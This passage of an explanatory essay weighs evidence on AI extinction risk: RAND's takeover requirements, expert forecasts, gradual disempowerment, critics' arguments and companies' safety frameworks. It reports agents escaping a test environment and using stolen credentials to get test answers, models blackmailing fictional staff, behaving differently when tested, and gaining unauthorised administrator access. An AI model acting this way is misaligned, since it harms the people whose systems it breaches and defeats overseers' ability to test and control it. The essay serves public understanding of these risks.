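- adopt extinction as an objective;
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
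- keep operating after society had collapsed, in order to finish off the survivors.

The team thought the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. They also thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

RAND considers an AI that attacks while people still run the world and survivors can hide. Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on extinction risk, replied that an AI could take control first and then order one part of the population to kill the rest. Past genocides needed little technology, and such an AI would have no deadline. The point is fair for isolated communities, which might outlast an epidemic but probably not a hostile ruler with centuries to find them. However, the AI would first have to win lasting control of the whole world, and the reply doesn't reduce that difficulty.

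The requirement that an AI adopt extinction as an objective is also open to dispute. Nick Bostrom argued that people depend on many local resources and are themselves made of useful ones, so an AI pursuing an unrelated goal could use up what they need to live. Sam Altman has made much the same argument, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes them both. RAND's three scenarios cover neither extinction as a side effect nor mirror life, the biological danger that Amodei describes. But an AI would need far more industrial power than AI systems control today to strip the planet of what people need.

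RAND's work suggests that extinction would be much harder to cause than catastrophe, but does not show that it is impossible. The study does not estimate its probability, and Vermeer does not think the remaining possibility justifies stopping AI, because people care about its benefits. He recommends measures that would be useful even if AI never threatened to kill everyone: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety.

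### Surveys and forecasts

Vermeer's team doubted that forecasts of extinction were very useful for policy. People still cite them often, so it matters who made the forecasts and what question they were asked.

The most quoted survey is of 2,778 AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 1,321 respondents answered this version of the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The full results appeared in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which cautions that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

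From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 subject experts and 80 superforecasters (people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate). Participants completed four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for accuracy, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing panel, which began with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's newest forecasts of catastrophe, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, appear in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panellists considered a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant,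 and a rapid one, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the results.

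| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 12% |
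| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
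| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 10% |

### Why the answers differ so much

Much of the variation in estimates comes from whether the question asks about catastrophe or extinction. In the 2022 tournament, experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as AI-caused extinction, and superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. That fits RAND's finding that the last survivors would be very hard to kill.

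The Delphi result looks far more alarming than the others because its threshold is far lower. The University of Queensland (2026) explained that any one of the harms in the definition is enough, and a $100 billion loss could happen without a single death. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same sum, or 50 deaths, to define a "major harm event". The median expert on its panel gave that a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. The Delphi experts also assumed at first that nobody would act to reduce the risks. When they assumed practical countermeasures, only 5 of the 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent.

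Small changes in wording can also change the estimates substantially. AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the question about AI advances in general, even though a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different researchers answered the two versions, but they came from the same pool, so it seems likely that the narrower wording made the danger easier to imagine.

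A median also hides the most worried respondents. In the AI Impacts survey the median was 5 per cent, but the mean was more than three times as high because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers surveyed, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

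Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and their average answer was 50.5 per cent. People who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey. Employees who speak publicly about extinction are also a self-selected group, and their figures rest on different assumptions. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent covers a decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent with no stated period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

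The 2022 tournament offers a partial test of whether superforecasters or experts forecast better. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This is a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction risk. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did best on short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than the others.

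### A decade's risk and a century's

The period a forecast covers is easy to overlook, but a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose one person puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent over ten years, and another puts it at 5 per cent over a century. If the chance of disaster is the same every year, r, then the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through ten is (1 − r)^10.

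For the 10 per cent forecast:

(1 − r)^10 = 0.90, so r = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05 per cent a year.

For the 5 per cent forecast:

(1 − r)^100 = 0.95, so r = 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05 per cent a year.

The higher headline figure is double the lower one, but it implies a yearly risk about 20 times as high. If its yearly risk of 1.05 per cent continued for a century, the total risk would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.90^10).

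This conversion works well for asteroids, since a year without an impact does not change the odds for the next. It can be badly misleading for AI, because the danger depends on what AI can do at the time. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AI able to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work would exist before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance after 2065. Someone who believes that only AI of this kind could cause a catastrophe should expect very little risk before it arrives and a great deal around the time it does.

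The risk could also fall after superintelligence arrives. Suppose a person expects it within ten years and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that alignment will fail when it arrives. If people keep control, they will have learned that their methods work, and the next decade may be much safer. The person's forecast for the century could therefore be only slightly above 10 per cent, far below 65 per cent.

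With rapid progress, the panel's median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. This is roughly 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and half as much afterwards. With slow progress, the medians were 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent, so the yearly risk more than doubles after 2030 and then falls after 2050. These yearly figures are rough because the medians for different dates may come from different people. Still, they show that dividing a forecast for a century by ten is not a reliable way to estimate the risk over the next decade.

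### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Some researchers expect humans to lose control gradually rather than in a single attack or takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that the danger may come from several parts of society at once, "each individually moving away from human influence and control" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Governments look after citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and military service, and companies need workers and customers. If AI supplied most of these things, institutions would have less reason to serve people and people would have less power to object, even with every AI system doing exactly what its owner wanted.

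Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and mostly leave it out of their discussion of active loss of control. Their evidence on jobs and human autonomy is relevant to its early stages, but it is mixed. About 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect, but studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among younger workers in the most exposed occupations. There is early evidence that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking. These findings are far from showing that people will permanently lose their influence over society.

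One advantage of the gradual account is that it requires none of the abilities on RAND's list, so no machine has to aim to kill people or hide from inspectors. But a slow process gives people time to notice and change course. Those who fear it reply that voters and workers would be losing their influence just as they needed it to correct the problem. The median expert on the forecasting panel gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that, if AI advances rapidly, two of eight large democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Authoritarian rule would remove one of the main ways people could object, though it is neither extinction nor rule by machines.

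The forecasts also depend on whether a gradual loss of human power counts as a disaster. The AI Impacts question covers such a loss because it includes permanent disempowerment. The panel's question requires more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years, so it excludes a world in which people slowly and peacefully lost all power, even though that would be an existential catastrophe in the philosophers' sense. Testing each model before its release would probably not prevent this outcome, since the harm would come from millions of systems that had each passed.

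### How far this supports the developers

Outside experts and AI companies mostly agree about misuse. People already use AI in cyberattacks, and the Safety Report and the UN panel both treat help with biological weapons as a serious concern. Forecasters rank the dangers a little differently from Amodei, who gives most space to biology. When asked how AI might first kill 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, the forecasters most often pointed to errors in critical infrastructure and to cyberattacks, and less often to deliberate weaponisation. A disaster of that size would be far smaller than the plague Amodei fears, so the two views are compatible.

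Independent assessors also agree that control is an unsolved problem. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as an open scientific question, and Hubinger and Pachocki wrote something similar about their own companies. So developers did not invent this part of the warning, whatever their reasons for repeating it.

The agreement does not extend to a high probability of extinction within a few years. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the panel gave a probability of 5 per cent by 2050. That is less than half of Hubinger's figure, over a period more than twice as long, and for a disaster that most of humanity could survive. Company researchers may know something that the panel does not, since they work with models that nobody outside has seen. They may also have joined these companies because they already expected AI to be this dangerous. The panel finished its forecasts on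 10 June 2026, a month before the agents broke out.

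## The case that the warning is exaggerated or harmful

People who argue over whether the risk is 10 per cent in a decade or 5 per cent by 2050 assume that extinction is the right thing to argue about. Many critics disagree. Some say talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI companies already do. Others expect society to absorb AI about as slowly as it absorbed electricity, with time to fix what goes wrong. Several people who sell AI, or the chips it runs on, think each company can keep its own products safe. News reports tend to call all of these critics sceptics, but Mark Zuckerberg would probably strongly oppose a law that satisfied the critics of AI's present harms.

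### People whom AI has already harmed

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Critics who focus on AI's present harms like to argue from evidence of this kind, with an identifiable product, a measured fault and known victims, and nobody can offer such evidence for extinction.

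Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors described language models in 2021 as "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without reference to meaning. When the letter asking for a six-month pause appeared in 2023, they replied that the harms of AI come from the people and companies that deploy it. They pointed to exploited workers, the taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, and the AI Now Institute, a research group she co-founded, have focused on that concentration, arguing that a handful of companies own the computing power and the data and make decisions that everyone else has to accept.

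If a chatbot has no will of its own, warning that it might seize power exaggerates what it can do and shifts blame from the company to the machine. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Their prediction is also a claim to authority. Davi Ottenheimer, an executive at the data-sharing company Inrupt, thought that releasing ChatGPT while calling it dangerous was "little more than a cynical ploy", according to TechTarget's *AI existential risk*. He advises business customers to ask any vendor who talks about safety exactly where the controls operate.

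The critics also assume that political attention is scarce. Abhishek Gupta, the late founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told TechTarget in 2023 that open letters about a pause used up attention without changing anything. On this view, time that legislators spend on superintelligence leaves them less time for problems such as biased hiring software.

Defenders of the warning reply that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk, since outside audits and incident reports could expose a discriminatory model as well as a deceptive one. They also point out that a self-interested warning can be true, and that many of the people giving it, such as Bengio, don't run AI companies. The claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce text without understanding it, is a weaker reason for calm than it used to be. When OpenAI's agents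 broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it made no difference to the victim whether the agents understood what they were doing. But the argument about corporate power doesn't depend on that claim, and it is as good as it was in 2021.

Some recent critics make that argument without reassuring readers about the danger. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk may back a slowdown for selfish reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The following month, the Hindustan Times opinion article *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026) argued that the real danger is corporate recklessness, not a superintelligence that decides to destroy humanity. It proposed making AI companies liable for their products, as companies in other industries are. Such a rule would cover part of what Amodei fears, because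 releasing a badly aligned agent would also be reckless.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who contributed to Bengio's review, made a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they don't mean trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

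Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people adopting those products. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, list large language models as an invention, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption. After that, people still have to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so he and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

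"AI as Normal Technology" calls superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive of it, and expects controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. It argues that if AI turns out to be normal, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse, because AI's dangers would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. Keeping AI in a few hands, it argues, would add to those dangers.

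Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities, so their essay is easier to reconcile with the developers' warning than either side usually admits. Someone could think that AI will probably behave like electricity and still see a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor can rule that out only if they are also right that AI will not suddenly accelerate.

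In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson found that the economic evidence so far fitted the "normal" view, but he was far more worried about safety, because models acquire dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They acknowledged that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a model. They argued that the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack.

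They still oppose trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nuclear non-proliferation took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and governments could enforce it to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are common knowledge, and models that anyone can download trail the best ones by months. Enforcement would therefore have to keep expanding, from restrictions on releasing frontier models to restrictions on open-weight models and even ordinary paid access. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still make it fail. They do see some use in testing models before release, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

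Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is to strengthen whatever an attacker would target. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching it. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and they have mostly helped defenders. Against biological attack, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and have trusted experts probe these defences for gaps. All these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

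They admit that the transition would not be smooth by default, since schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and that the US government is bad at the sustained funding and coordination that resilience requires. So their remedy relies on the same institutions whose failures, by their own account, make drastic action tempting. The analogy with computer worms is also limited, because a worm can cost billions of dollars but leaves engineers alive to fix the flaw, whereas an engineered plague might spread faster than anyone could learn from it.

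Resilience to misuse also has little bearing on AI that acts on its own. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI safely without aligning it. The slow-adoption argument looks weakest at AI companies, where models already write most of the code. AI can help build its successor even if hospitals are slow to adopt it. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, also denies that gradual effects would make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

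Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved some way towards studying that possibility. In November 2026 they started a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they count alignment as one defence among several. They also plan regular tests for signs of recursive self-improvement. In STABL's first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work, where it has not. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly concludes that AI speeds up its own development but that this will not produce a sudden take-off. Newer agents could overturn the STABL result within months, so its founders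 intend to keep repeating the test.

Their programme of resilience also puts them at odds with many critics of AI's present harms. It would have schools and hospitals adapt to AI, while many of these critics would rather make AI companies adapt to schools and hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues object to people who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and try to keep AI from disturbing them, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Audrey Watters, a critic of AI in education, rejected even the label in a talk that same month, Watters (2026), *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

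### Leaving safety to each company

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Zuckerberg replied on X that nobody will want to use agents that don't do what they ask, and that this gives laboratories a "strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that he cited as proof Meta's decision to hold back its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that the delay lasted several months and quotes him as saying that companies already face "significant liability" for harm. He wanted laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

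Zuckerberg repeated the argument later that month, saying that companies worried about safety could pause by themselves, as The Express Tribune reported in *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). By then, plaintiffs were making much the same argument in an antitrust suit against four of his rivals, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*.

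Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agrees that a company should pause if it finds a product unsafe. At a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post, he said that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" and that they need no new laws. He and Zuckerberg therefore accept that AI can be dangerous, but they treat the danger as a product defect that the maker can find and has good reason to fix.

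Others in the industry go further. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because software is not alive and wants nothing. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has said that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Defenders of the warning can accept both points. A chess program has no desires, yet it captures its opponent's pieces when that helps it win. When Claude blackmailed fictional employees in experiments, its behavior worried Anthropic regardless of whether the model wanted anything.

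Zuckerberg's case is harder to answer, because customers do abandon products that disobey them. But they can punish only the faults they notice, and a model that behaves well when it detects a test might also behave well in front of customers. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack is satisfied if the model obeys him, and his victims have no say. A model that a company uses only internally, to build the next one, has no outside customers. Liability also works badly for the largest harms. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and Amodei has warned of damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which could exceed what some companies are able to pay.

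At the conference where Huang spoke, Amodei told companies to look at their own records when a competitor has an accident. He also said that businesses were using perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of existing AI's potential value to them, so AI companies would still have plenty to sell even under a complete freeze. Altman accepts that monitoring and similar precautions have "significant costs" but thinks they are well worth it, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Bill Gates, who has no laboratory of his own, called the idea that the industry can regulate itself "insane" in The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026).

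Some dissenters fear restrictions on AI more than AI itself. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted in Willison (2026), would rather open up self-improving AI to as many people as possible than slow it down, because he fears a dangerous imbalance of power. Zuckerberg also writes of keeping the "right balance of power", and Whittaker shares the worry about concentration, though she would not trust Meta to address it. Wide access would give better tools to defenders, as Kapoor and Narayanan hope, but also to attackers.

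### Asking how it would happen

Critics from all of these camps ask the people who predict extinction to explain how it would happen. Brian Green, director of technology ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, told TechTarget that AI currently has no clear way to gain a will of its own and attack humankind. He thinks people are far more likely to use AI for such an attack than AI is to launch one by itself. Andreessen asked in 2023 what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know the danger was getting close.

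A common reply is that you can be sure a chess grandmaster will beat you without knowing which moves she will play, since you would be as good as she is if you could predict them. The reply is right that a prediction doesn't need such details, but the grandmaster has a record of beating people and the rules of chess define winning, while no AI has a record of overthrowing anyone.

The physicist Leo Szilard offers a closer comparison. In 1933 he saw that a chain reaction could release the energy of the atom if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He didn't know which element would do it, and physicists did not establish that uranium could until 1939. Anyone who had refused to listen until Szilard named the element would have lost years. But he did have a mechanism, and he could say what experiment would prove him right or wrong. (He is also a flattering example, because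 history remembers the alarms that came true.)

Detailed scenarios can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI. Suppose a story of how AI takes over has six steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of the whole story is 0.7^6, or about 12 per cent. Refuting one scenario, however, does little to reduce the total risk if there are many others. With ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent, and ruling out one route lowers it only to about 8.6 per cent.

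Real routes to extinction are not independent, though, because they share steps. RAND's four requirements apply whichever weapon an AI uses. Bostrom's argument about resources doesn't require an AI whose goal is extinction, but it does require one that people cannot stop. If a critic showed that one of the shared steps was impossible, that would rule out many scenarios at once.

Critics can fairly ask how an AI would come to have a harmful goal, why people would fail to notice or stop it, and why losing control would kill everyone rather than just leave them powerless. They can also ask what signs would show the danger approaching or receding. Someone who expects extinction within ten years and wants to halt an industry owes a fuller account than someone who wants more research. But asking which pathogen an AI would use, or on what date, demands more detail than any forecast of a novel threat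 can give, and a detailed answer might help a terrorist.

Developers have explained loss of control much better than they have explained why everyone would die. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI director, is more specific than most. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he describes a concrete scenario and gives a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Events can soon support or undermine this forecast, but it concerns the overthrow of a government, which would be far less than the death of every human.

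Sceptics also need to justify their position. Zuckerberg has not explained how customers would detect a fault that a model hides from its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor have done better by trying to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement about how fast AI will advance is smaller than it looks. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 per cent. This was their main disagreement, but neither thought the gap was huge, and they agreed that even a 20 per cent chance called for a plan. They also differed over how well such systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current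 models mostly seem nice.

Other disputes are about how institutions behave, and there is already a record of that. Zuckerberg's argument depends on companies voluntarily holding back when they find a danger, and Kapoor and Narayanan's depends on governments paying for unglamorous defences before a disaster. If the critics who focus on present harms are right, attention to extinction should have crowded out laws and money for the people AI already hurts, and the companies that give the warning should have gained from it. Anyone who wants to restrict AI the way governments restrict uranium has to show that the law can contain a dangerous capability for longer than the few months it takes open-weight models to catch up with the frontier.

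## Whether AI companies act as if they believe it

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI have all warned in public that AI could end in disaster, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta treats the danger mostly as a product fault. Of the five signs of seriousness, however, public statements take the least effort. All five companies have published safety policies, but most have since weakened the promises that are hardest to keep. Outsiders know very little about how much any of them spends on safety.

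### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

In a safety framework, a company describes a capability that would be dangerous (the threshold), tests each new model for it, and applies a particular safeguard if the model has it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares the frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it would make existing routes to such harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it would open new ones. Testers often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and give it extra tools, because refusals can hide what a determined attacker could get the model to do. A model at the High level needs protection against theft and misuse.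 At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development and may have to halt the work.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that its staff get a warning. It also matches each critical level to a standard of security against theft, with the strictest for a model that could automate AI research. Meta gives its models simple hacking challenges, then gives harder ones to the models that do well. xAI sets numerical pass marks for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control, but it doesn't specify which safeguard it will apply when a model fails.

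These thresholds concern catastrophes short of extinction. xAI's definition of a catastrophic event starts at just over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, which a plane crash or a bad storm can cause. It makes sense for a company to act long before everyone's life is at stake, so having a framework is weak evidence that the company fears extinction.

Most thresholds are also descriptions rather than numbers, so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. This happened after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, when two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to get the answers to their test. Several outside experts thought the models might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Only OpenAI could decide whether the pledge applied, and Nolan (2026), in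 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the company had not confirmed whether the models had crossed the threshold.

### Promises to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including all five of these, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments made no exception for what competitors might do, but no one could enforce them. The French company Mistral also signed and still has no framework of its own.

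Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had committed to such a pause, but under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it will only consider one, and its decision will depend partly on what its competitors are doing. The policy also separates the safeguards that Anthropic will apply whatever happens from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry.

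OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it can adjust its safeguards if other developers' models have already raised the level of risk. It may do so only if the change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. This has some logic, because refusing to answer a question about explosives achieves little if a rival's model answers it. But if every company has a clause like this, the least careful developer can gradually lower the standard for all of them.

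Other revisions have made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and high-risk use of models inside the company, and Meta's now covers loss of control. Anthropic has committed to outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether it follows its own procedures. Overall, the frameworks cover more dangers than they did in 2024, but the companies commit to doing less when they find one.

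It is often unclear who could stop a release against a chief executive's wishes. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. Outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI names nobody with that power. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, though it too has kept the power to rewrite its scaling policy.

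Seven outside reviewers graded the companies for the institute on 37 indicators, using the American grading scale that runs from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
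| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own models, and the research it does or supports. The reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind some credit for research but found that none had an explicit strategy. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

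Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI, and that several of the reviewers share its fears, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger. They may mark harshly, but that would affect every company, so it doesn't explain why xAI did so much worse than Anthropic. The index also rewards disclosure, which is a better reason for caution. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may do more than outsiders can see. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before the breach of Hugging Face and the promises that followed it.

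xAI has the widest gap between words and conduct. Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent, but the reviewers found no evidence that his company had a meaningful safety team. Meta's grade is also poor, but its conduct is consistent with Zuckerberg's public position, since he doesn't claim to expect a catastrophe.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, ahead of its first public sale of shares in November. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The concern is that companies might build and run such systems without appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone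 misuses or weaponises them or the systems act with a high degree of autonomy.

The passage is weaker evidence of what the company believes than its place in a prospectus suggests. Investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits something important, whereas chief executives can exaggerate in an essay at little legal risk. But a company gets into trouble mainly for warning its investors too little, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. The passage also says only that people have raised concerns, which would be true even if the directors thought those people were wrong.

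Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice in its prospectus. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, the prospectus understates what Anthropic's leaders believe.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing has attracted more attention than it deserves, because many of its pages cover ordinary problems, such as losing key staff. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX.

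Anthropic's specific admissions are better evidence because they concern things that outsiders mostly don't know. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

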